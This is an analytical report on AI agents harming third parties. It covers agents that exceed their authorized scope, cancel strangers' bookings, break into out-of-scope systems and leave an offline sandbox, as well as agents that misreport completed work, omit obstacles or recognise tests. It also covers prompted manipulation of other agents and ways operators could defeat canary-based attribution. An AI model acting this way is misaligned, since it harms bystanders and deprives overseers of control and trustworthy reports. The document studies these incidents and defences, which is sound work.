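Agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails and later the contents of nine, none of which concerned that researcher. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the email that contained it. The people who had written to these agents were third parties with no say in who read their messages. This obedience is also a risk when agents meet, because a competitor's agent is another non-owner. An agent that does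 what a plausible stranger asks might give up its operator's place in a class if another agent asked it to. The study showed agents obeying people but did not test this situation.

The denial-of-service case is weaker evidence about AI. A researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations, and each agent, without telling the owner, started a file that kept growing. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Large attachments can fill a mailbox whether or not an agent reads it. The agents created the growing files, but the paper doesn't show that these brought down the server.

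The looping case is a clearer example of agents using up resources together. Ash and Flux stopped by themselves after an hour. By then they had gone beyond their instructions and designed a system for coordinating their work. In a related test, Ash answered a request to monitor a file by starting two programs that would never stop, then reported that the job was done.

### What agents passed to one another

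Case 10 is the best evidence of an unsafe practice passing between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store it in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added instructions for Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down and to remove certain members. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied whenever the researcher reworded the instruction. Ash also sent Jarvis a link to the document and explained it, though nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis followed the rules.

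The same openness also spread caution. After their owner sent a routine reminder to check their email, Doug and Mira posted summaries of their recent work. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, and saw that Mira had granted the same researcher's identical request. Doug warned Mira that this looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

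Doug and Mira shared an owner, and Ash and Flux appear to have shared one too. Jarvis's owner was a fictional character. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents whose operators have competing interests. The one clear exception involved an agent from outside the study. After Ash posted about the secret on Moltbook, a social network for agents, this agent put Ash on a list for "arrest" and accused it of stealing a password. But the password was invented, and the researcher who had supplied it had asked Ash to delete the email. No one on the team prompted the accusation, but it is unknown whether the other agent's operator did.

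During set-up, one agent answered the same emails again and again without anyone provoking it. Its owner had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but the instruction did not say when to stop. If the person at the other end had also used an agent with that instruction, each reply could have triggered another. An instruction like this is more likely to cause trouble in ordinary use than a planted constitution.

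Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Their agents seldom acted without a person prompting them.

### Agent marketplaces

Commerce brings together agents whose operators have different interests. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 agents for businesses such as restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find the business that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. With a perfect search tool, some models came close to the best possible result.

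But the agents strongly preferred whichever business made the first offer. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues put its advantage over later ones at 10 to 30 times. The preference was weakest in one case where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better food. Businesses would then race to respond first, as customers did in the gym example.

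When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. All these models are now at least a year old, and agents in the simulated market couldn't learn from earlier purchases. A restaurant that loses a sale because it answered late also isn't harmed in the sense used here, because nobody needed its permission to buy elsewhere. The experiment still shows how agents could make a market work badly for everyone even if none of them breaks a rule.

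*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, approached the price that balances supply and demand less reliably than people do.

### Crawlers and customers' agents

According to *terms.txt* (2026), the security company Imperva found that automated programs made 51% of requests across its customers' sites in 2024 and more than 53% in 2025. *terms.txt* notes that these figures do not separate AI agents from other automated programs, so they do not show whether agents are already crowding public websites.

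*FP-Agent* (2026) divides AI visitors into four groups. Training crawlers collect text to build models, and search crawlers build an index. Assistant crawlers fetch a page when someone asks a question, and browsing agents carry out tasks such as filling in a form. Only a browsing agent is likely to book the last place in a class. Some browsing agents run in the user's browser, so a count of crawlers that announce themselves can miss them.

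Most of the AI traffic that companies have classified comes from crawlers. *terms.txt* cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showing that training made up 72% of requests from AI crawlers in July 2024 and 79% a year later. Search fell from 26% to 17%, while all other purposes combined rose from 2% to 4%.

Crawlers can still strain a site's servers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment with a cache, which stores copies of pages so that a server doesn't have to produce them again. Requests that the cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic reached a quarter of the total, and tripled when all the traffic was AI. But an AI search service can fetch an article once and reuse it for many people. An agent looking for a free place needs current availability, so 200 customers' agents are more likely to send 200 separate requests.

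Services may be able to tell these visitors apart. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared AI agents with 30 human volunteers and three traditional crawlers by the traces each left on a server. Unlike the crawlers, the agents ran the scripts in a web page. The researchers collected these traces on a test site, so a live service would have to check how many real customers the method mistakes for agents.

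### Measuring harm in live commerce

These studies contain very little direct evidence of independently operated agents harming people in live commerce. The simulated markets had no real customers, most of the agents known to have interacted in *Agents of Chaos* shared an owner, and traffic figures do not show whom a visitor displaced. The gym agent displaced a real person, but no one has reported a second agent competing with it.

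A large booking service could supply the missing measurement. For each booking, the service would record which account made it, which account changed or cancelled it, and whether a person or an agent appeared to be running each session. To check that classification, it could ask a sample of customers whether they had used an agent. The main results would be how many bookings per thousand were cancelled by another customer's agent, and how often people booking by hand failed to get a slot as the number of agents grew.

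Popular classes attract more agents and also fill up faster, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effects of popularity to agents. To avoid this, the service could choose half its popular classes at random and allocate their places by a draw, while leaving the others first come, first served. If people booking by hand did much better in the draws than in the other classes, the difference would show how much first come, first served disadvantages them. Measuring cancellations by strangers would need a large sample. If the service checked 3,000 bookings and found no such cancellations, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

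## How security assumptions change

Anyone who protects a booking system starts from a threat model, an idea of who might misuse the system, what they want and what they can do. This determines which defences look worth paying for. Most defences in use today are based on three older threat models, none of which fully fits an agent carrying out a task for a paying customer.

### Outsiders, insiders and confused deputies

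A malicious outsider has no right to use the system and wants something to sell or hold to ransom. Owners keep outsiders out with passwords and firewalls, and guard most carefully the records a thief would want, such as card numbers. Bird's agent logged in with a valid membership and interfered with a place on a gym's waiting list, which a thief would have no reason to steal.

A dishonest insider abuses an account he already has, like a clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical file. Employers vet their staff, split sensitive jobs between two people, keep logs, and dismiss anyone they catch. These measures work best against someone who knows he is doing wrong and has a job to lose. A gym does not vet its members' software, and no threat could have deterred Bird from a cancellation he had not asked for.

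In the third model, someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

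Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Adding rules failed because each new permission created a security hole and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. He preferred capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. With capabilities, a user who wants notes written to a file gives the compiler a ticket for that file, and ordinary users have no ticket for the bills.

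Hardy's model fits the gym case if the deputy is the booking software. The software needed authority over every member's booking, and it used that authority on behalf of a member who had no right to cancel a stranger's booking. The agent was in the position of Hardy's user, who supplied the file name. Nobody had tricked the agent, as an attacker would in a prompt injection, and it was using Bird's login on Bird's behalf. The model explains how the software failed, but not why an ordinary customer's errand would lead to a request to cancel someone else's booking.

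Saltzer and Schroeder observe that people seldom try improper routes in normal use, so mistakes that open those routes go unnoticed (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Agents weaken that assumption, because an agent looking for a way past an obstacle may try an improper route while doing a normal job.

### Why so many weaknesses went unused

A weakness can also remain harmless for years because it takes too much effort to exploit. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls this effort the work factor and advises designers to compare it with a potential attacker's resources. For example, a password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, whereas a program that tries 1,000 a second needs less than eight minutes.

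According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor applied only "imperfectly" to computers. One difficulty is that a designer can count possible passwords but not the steps needed to find an unknown bug. Finding a missing check, for example, might take ten minutes or ten weeks, depending on who is looking.

The cost of an attack also helps explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many neglect basic precautions. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), point out that an attacker who targets large numbers of people must make a profit overall. A dog's name may occasionally be enough to get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

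Suppose each name takes six minutes of labour to find at 50 dollars an hour, or 5 dollars, and one name in 10,000 opens an account worth 2,000 dollars. Finding a million names would cost 5 million dollars and yield 200,000 dollars. If an agent could find each name for 10 cents, the same attack would cost 100,000 dollars and make a profit of 100,000 dollars. The figures are invented, but a fall in cost can make an old weakness worth exploiting in this way even if nothing else changes.

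Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that such attackers need techniques that scale. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from those that take effort for each one. Agents reduce the effort per victim, so they could make some attacks of the second kind cheap enough to repeat, though each attempt would still have a computing cost.

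These studies describe criminals. Unlike a criminal, an agent on an errand does not have to search for a promising victim, because the operator has already told it which service to use. It also doesn't need to get anything it can sell. A place in Tuesday's class may be worth 20 dollars to a member but nothing to a thief. Many small flaws were safe because people with the skill to exploit them had no motive, while customers with a motive lacked the skill and patience that an agent can provide.

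### A flaw worth 20 dollars

Suppose exploiting a flaw is worth 20 dollars to a customer. If it takes her ten hours and her time is worth 50 dollars an hour, she spends 500 dollars' worth of time to gain 20 dollars. If an agent can do it for her with 2 dollars of computing, she comes out 18 dollars ahead.

Two dollars is a realistic order of magnitude. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 4.00 dollars per task on a general benchmark, compared with 6.24 dollars for its predecessor, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost 1.01 dollars. Finding a security flaw is a different kind of task and could cost much more or much less. A subscriber may pay nothing for another attempt until she reaches her usage limit.

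Most searches will fail, which raises the cost of each success. If one site in five has a usable flaw and each search costs 2 dollars, the agent spends an average of 10 dollars per flaw found. If only one site in ten has a flaw, the average is 20 dollars, which is all the flaw is worth, so the agent breaks even. Well-defended systems are still far too expensive to attack for so little. In AISI's test on a hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra used 168 dollars of computing per success, more than eight times the value of this flaw. The fall in cost therefore matters most for minor flaws, which owners had the least reason to fix.

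People also hold back for reasons other than effort. Suppose a member reads about the flaw online and could use it in six minutes, which she values at 5 dollars. She would gain 15 dollars. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the gym will cancel her membership, which is worth 400 dollars to her, the expected penalty is 20 dollars, and she is better off leaving the flaw alone. She might also be ashamed to take a place from someone she sees every week.

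An agent has no membership to lose and will not meet the other members. If it counted its operator's expected penalty, exploiting the flaw would be worth 20 − 2 − 20 = −2 dollars, so it would leave the flaw alone. But an operator who does not know about the flaw cannot warn the agent about the penalty. Training can give a model something that works like a conscience, but it has to work when the agent decides, and the operator may not be watching then.

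### What service owners can do

Dubach recommends in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that security controls be assigned to whoever owns the relevant part of the system. Service owners cannot choose which agents use their services, but they can decide what an agent's request can change.

**Checking permission for each record.** When a member asks to cancel a booking, the software should refuse unless her account made the booking or she is a member of staff with the right to cancel it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires such a check on every access to every object. There is good evidence that these checks stop agents, but they have to cover everything. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys during the July attack, but the agents still accessed one object containing 136 keys.

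One check may take a programmer only a few minutes, but a booking system with 60 operations needs 60 checks, each tested with two accounts. The gym may also have to wait for its software supplier to do the work. The most likely failure is forgetting one operation. Even a complete set of checks does not prevent harm from permitted actions, such as reserving places in five classes and attending one.

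In its notice on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate advises developers of online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. Stronger authentication would have helped little, because the agent already had a member's valid login. Scanning is more relevant, but an automated scanner can miss this kind of flaw unless someone has specified which bookings belong to whom.

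**Capping request rates.** A limit of 60 requests an hour per account would cut the load from the 200 booking agents in the earlier example by five-sixths. That would protect a server from overload but do little to stop an agent from exploiting a security flaw. The agents that probed the University of New Mexico's library and Data USA sent so few suspicious requests that this limit would have stopped neither group. A limit can also lock out a customer who refreshes the page too often. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends that automated responses to security incidents be narrow and reversible, which would limit the harm from such mistakes.

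A service can make cancellations reversible by keeping a cancelled booking on file for a day, notifying the person who held it, and restoring their original position if they object. In the gym case this would probably have repaired most of the damage, since Bird asked for a reversal as soon as he learned of the cancellation. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) calls the harm reversible, but the agent could not restore the person's place, and rejoining at the end of the list would leave them worse off than before the cancellation.

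Restoring a waiting-list position is easy. Restoring a place in a full class is harder, because the service must either leave the place empty for a while or take it back from the next customer. Somebody must also notice the change in time to reverse it, and the reading of a confidential file cannot be reversed.

A service could offer agents an official interface for seeing available places, booking one, and cancelling their own operator's bookings. It could issue a token that covers only one member's reservations, which is close to Hardy's idea of a capability. The evidence that this would reduce misuse is indirect. In Mouzouni's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely used a planted file when the honest route was easy, but it sometimes used an exposed secret even then.

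The service has to build and maintain the official interface, which may attract more agents. A bigger problem is that the interface cannot create extra places. Once the class is full, an agent still has the same reason to look for another way in, so the old interface needs permission checks too. To measure the benefit, a service could offer the official interface to a random half of its members and compare how often each group's accounts tried to change other people's bookings.

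### What operators can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an agent that may cause harm without intending to. For example, an agent that compares class times could use an account that can read the timetable but not make bookings.

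Setting up an account with limited permissions takes time, and the operator may forget a permission that the task requires. The agent then gets stuck, which leads some agents to look for flaws in the software. Operators who restrict permissions therefore also need to tell the agent what to do when this happens. The main weakness of restricting permissions is that an operator can only withhold those that the service keeps separate. Bird could not have given his agent a login limited to cancelling his own bookings, because the gym's software let any member cancel anyone's.

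**Limiting where the agent can go.** Dubach points out that a prompt tells a model to stay inside a boundary, while a network rule can enforce it. According to OpenAI, the instructions in AISI's tests on the live internet identified the practice networks and named several systems as out of scope, but the agents had internet access and some went outside the practice networks.

A network rule can fail too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. An operator who relies on alarms therefore needs a person or system ready to act on them. Restricting network access also makes an agent less useful for jobs such as searching unfamiliar sites for the cheapest flight,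 and it doesn't prevent harm on permitted sites.

**Approving actions that affect others.** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those involving third-party services or other users. Everett Lupton, an attorney quoted by Live Science, objects that nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. He recommends adding access limits, detailed logs and an automatic stop.

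Requiring an operator's approval is practical if the software requests it only for the actions that matter. Suppose an errand takes 400 actions, of which five change something. At 20 seconds each, approving all 400 would take more than two hours, while approving the five would take under two minutes. It is harder to pick out the five and describe them properly. The prompt "Cancel booking 4471?" does not show that the booking belongs to a stranger. Even a clear prompt would not protect the stranger if the operator wanted the place badly enough to approve the cancellation.

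### What developers can do

A developer can change how a model behaves for all its customers at once. It can train the model to stay within scope, test whether it does, and withhold it if the results are poor. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

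According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 errands run into an obstacle. Of these, 120 have a permitted alternative, such as another class on the same day, and 80 have none. A model that gives up at every obstacle completes 800 errands. A model that never gives up might complete all 1,000, but it has to break a rule in 80 of them. The best model completes 920 and reports that it could not do the rest. Training a model to be more or less persistent at every obstacle cannot produce this behavior, because the model has to keep trying when a permitted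 alternative exists and stop when none does.

Test results from earlier models show how hard it is to tell whether training has worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still rarely. OpenAI then used the Hugging Face attack as the basis for a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but does not make clear whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were also off.

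AISI's supply-chain test reversed the order of the two models, with GPT-6 Astra attacking out-of-scope software more often. Both results could be right if OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid misconduct like that at Hugging Face and the training did not carry over to a different setting. The model may instead have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this doubt and notes that OpenAI made the test by planting a second answer in the software around some of the hardest hacking problems.

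OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This simulation is more relevant to everyday work, and the result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show.

OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was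 being tested.

Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company had not entirely solved that problem when it released the next version. Without comparable rates for both models, outsiders cannot judge how much the delay of nearly two months achieved. The decision does show that a developer can detect excessive persistence before release and delay a launch because of it. But it offers limited protection to a service's owner, because OpenAI sets its own standard and does not control other companies' models that visit the same website.

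Outside evaluators could make the tests more credible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine what OpenAI's alignment evaluations miss. It would also help to test agents on ordinary errands on realistic websites, with obstacles and flaws that the developer has not seen in advance.

### Ordinary bugs or a new cost?

Some security specialists see little new in these incidents. Scott Cadzow, who chairs a European standards committee on securing AI, told Live Science that "for us this doesn't change anything", though he was talking about the security of AI systems in general, not small websites. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes similar advice from the Australian government to its agencies. The advisory accepts that AI has cut the time needed for an attack from days to hours, but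 it recommends fixing long-neglected basics and says that agencies do not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

The gym case supports this view. Checking who may cancel a booking was good practice decades before language models existed, and a curious member could have exploited the missing check by hand. Adding the check would also protect customers from anyone else who tried to cancel their bookings, including criminals and dishonest staff, whatever anyone later decides about agents.

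Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the July attack, concluding that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave far more evidence for investigators to interpret. Hugging Face has an interest in describing the attack as exceptional, and the agents were doing a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards. But its conclusion still applies to less capable agents if enough of them visit the same service.

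Suppose a missing security check costs 500 dollars to add and, without agents, leaving it out would cause an expected loss of 100 dollars over the life of the software. An owner who considers only her own finances has no reason to add it. If agents raise the expected loss to 2,000 dollars, she should add it, but she is then paying 500 dollars because other people chose to use agents. If 100,000 small services are in the same position, their owners spend 50 million dollars in total before anyone has attacked them. The owners may gain nothing from agents, even if some of their customers gain a convenient assistant.

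Those who blame ordinary bugs can reply that the owner's accounts left out her customers' losses. The person on the waiting list relied on the gym to protect her place, and the gym owed her that protection whether the threat was an agent or another member. This reply is convincing for services that hold other people's bookings or data, and it suggests that the owner should already have spent the 500 dollars.

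The argument that victims should improve their security is much less convincing for the German wiki. DseWiki let anyone edit its pages because its owner wanted it that way, so there was no missing check to add. He could close the site to strangers or keep cleaning up after agents, and either choice would leave him worse off. The University of New Mexico still had to investigate even though its defences appear to have held. In such cases, the agent's operator or developer was the one who could have prevented the harm, and better security by the victim would not have helped much.

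Official guidance in Australia increasingly accepts that the threat has grown, but mostly recommends established remedies. In its July guidance on AI-enabled attacks, the Australian Signals Directorate warned that malicious actors could use AI to target many victims at once and to combine several less severe flaws. Its notice on the gym case extended the concern to agents without malicious operators, advising online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". On 24 September, the day Albanese spoke about the Medicare break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an alert on the risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations and rated it High. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) also mentions a mandatory direction that the Department of Home Affairs issued to government bodies after the break-in.

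This advice is sound, but a small business may struggle to follow it. The notice on the gym case refers organisations to the July guidance, which the directorate wrote for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises. It says that security practices should suit an organisation's size, but a gym that rents its booking software can do little more than ask the supplier whether the checks exist.

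Records of refused requests would help show how much agents have changed the threat. Once a service checks permission for each booking, it can also log every refused attempt to change someone else's. If those refusals rise faster than the number of customers and come mostly from sessions that agents appear to be running, minor flaws have become more dangerous. If they stay rare, the problem is mainly software that needed repair anyway.

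## Identifying the operator and telling the injured party

A log of refused requests shows a service's owner which account and network address each one came from. In the gym case, such a log would lead to Bird, a paying member. But many agents connect without an account, and the log may then lead only to a company that rents out computers.

### What the traffic reveals

According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), 98.5% of the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from addresses on Microsoft Azure. Microsoft may be able to look up which customer was renting the computer at the time of an edit, but the owner of a small wiki would probably need a court order to learn the customer's name.

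Agents that run in their operator's browser share its address and saved logins, so their requests look like the operator's. An agent can also act under someone else's identity, as some did with exposed access keys and accounts left by earlier agents. The log then points to the wrong person or session.

Hugging Face had a security team and detailed logs but could not tell whose agents had attacked it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. Chocron and colleagues note that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

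### Tracing an agent through the model host's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link what the injured party sees to the records of the company hosting the model. They call this problem agent attribution, and their solution relies on canaries, distinctive markers placed in content the agent will read. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the injured party. The method requires the hosting company's cooperation but not the operator's.

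1. The authority puts a marker where the agent will read it, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to the agent's message.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating host.
4. Each host searches the sessions that were active in that window. An agent normally passes what it reads to the model, so the marker should appear in the logged input, which the host has linked to an account.
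5. The host warns or suspends the account's owner, or gives the authority a ranked list of matches to investigate.

This works very well in the laboratory for operators who aren't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they placed in a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a practice server's replies. The main difficulty is getting the marker into the model's input. Some agents have a second model summarise each web page first, which can remove the marker. The visible markers with reported results still got through more than 60% of the time.

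A malicious operator can destroy exact codes by rewriting everything the agent reads. To handle this, the researchers used combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. They picked five at random from a list of 30, and the host counted a conversation as a match if it detected at least three of them. This method matched 96.4% of marked conversations and 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, about 150 unmarked ones would match alongside the right one. For web pages, where a match required four of the five properties, the false-match rate was 10.6%, or about 1,060 in 10,000.

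If the authority ran the procedure three times with separate draws and the errors were independent, the chance of an innocent conversation matching every time would fall to about three in a million, while the right one would match every time in about 90% of cases. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a long, varied conversation may match repeatedly. An operator who knew the list and rewrote each listed property cut detection in conversations to 19.2%. For harm that nobody intended, the results for exact codes matter more.

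The method has other gaps that do affect ordinary errands. It works only if the agent is still reading something when the authority starts looking for it, and an agent that has cancelled one booking may never return. A booking system could address this by putting a fresh reference number on every page and recording it, since Chocron and colleagues allow any long string that is unique within the time window to serve as a marker. The marker would then exist before anything went wrong, though the host would still need to have kept its logs.

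The method can't trace agents that run on their operator's own computers, with no outside host. It can find an operator who switches between hosts, as the matplotlib agent's did, only if the right host takes part. Even a correct match may lead to a company that sells an assistant to thousands of customers through one account, and that company would then have to search its own records. The experiments used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and 15 practice hacking challenges, so they don't show how well the search would work in a real host's logs.

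### Agents that identify themselves

An agent could instead declare who runs it. Many automated visitors already send a name with each request, and some traffic on DseWiki carried the name of ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page-fetching service. Anyone can copy a name, but a signed request is harder to fake. The sender keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the receiving service uses to check that the request came from someone who holds the secret key.

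The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a standard for signing web requests in 2024 and has since begun adapting it for automated visitors. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. An identifier might name only the developer, or also the operator and the particular agent. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the summer's disclosures, advises companies to check that each machine identity belongs to one system, with a stated purpose, owner and period of authorization.

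Signatures identify only the agents that use them. A service could refuse unsigned requests from agents, but an unsigned agent in an ordinary browser looks much like a person, so strict enforcement would also shut out customers. A stolen signing key would point to the wrong party, just as a borrowed password does. A signature also does not make a request permissible. The gym agent could have signed its cancellation, and the software would still have accepted it.

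Most operators who cause harm by accident have no reason to hide, so their agents will probably declare an identity more often than criminals' agents will. This difference would shrink if services blocked every agent that declared one, because operators would then be better off not declaring. Tracing is slower and needs more cooperation, but it can work for hosted agents that declared nothing.

### The privacy objection

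To find one agent, the host must search the sessions of many people who have done nothing wrong. A false match could put an innocent customer under investigation. Hosts would also have a reason to keep records of conversations that they might otherwise delete. A company could plant a marker on its website to learn which journalist's agent was reading it. The operator wouldn't know, because the host keeps each request confidential.

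Chocron and colleagues reply that the search stays inside the host's systems and does not show the authority unrelated conversations. Hosts would accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and log them for audit. Someone would review a match before acting on it, and the threshold would depend on how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers add that ordinary operators would not have to register or reveal themselves all the time, whereas an identifier sent with every request could let services track an operator across sites.

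These replies deal fairly well with exposure to the authority, but less well with abuse of the request itself. The proposed authorities include private companies, and a platform's abuse team may have its own reasons for wanting a name. In accidental cases, the host could often avoid the problem by passing the complaint to the operator without revealing the operator's name. That would be enough to stop a runaway agent, but the injured party would need the name to claim damages. A court or other independent body could decide whether a request for the name was justified.

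### How long it took to tell the injured party

In several of the known cases, the developer knew who was operating the agent long before the injured party did. The dates in the table come from Lowenstein Sandler and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Case | Activity | First to notice | When the injured party heard from those responsible |
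|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | By OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, by searching its logs | 27 July |
| AISI's runs | 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI told GitHub before publishing on 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September |

AISI was the quickest of these to find its own incident. Its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent had approached maintainers. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the two organisations removed what the agent had left and notified affected users. AISI needed GitHub's help because it could not easily contact every user itself.

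OpenAI notified Services Australia of the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened. Its security team documented the incident after 55 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to write to the agency. It sent the email to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

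Digital Trends reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* helps explain the choice of address, since under it OpenAI prefers to report flaws in other organisations' software to private security inboxes. That is sensible when a researcher has found a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had already used this one. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the email's opening, which calls the matter a "security vulnerability", and its sign-off, "Best". A busy employee could easily mistake such a message for a routine tip. Services Australia added to the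 delay by handling its inbox slowly, but OpenAI could have telephoned the agency.

### Security incident or misalignment?

OpenAI classified the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because it had security consequences for OpenAI and others. This triggered the company's usual incident response, and OpenAI says it disclosed the attack the next day. It classified the DseWiki activity as misalignment, similar to model behaviour it had already described in its research, which did not lead to a comparable disclosure.

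The two labels serve different purposes. A security team needs to shut out an intruder and repair the damage, while alignment researchers want to know why a model behaved as it did. Neither label determines whether an outsider was harmed. DseWiki's owner had hours of cleanup to do regardless of what OpenAI called the cause.

Critics objected that this left the company too much discretion. eSecurity Planet argued that without clearer standards, companies have considerable room to decide which behaviour deserves public scrutiny. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI itself said the distinction was becoming harder to maintain. OpenAI had pointed out that the industry lacked a standard, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* drily concluded that people should expect more incidents.

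On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme under which any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into this last group.

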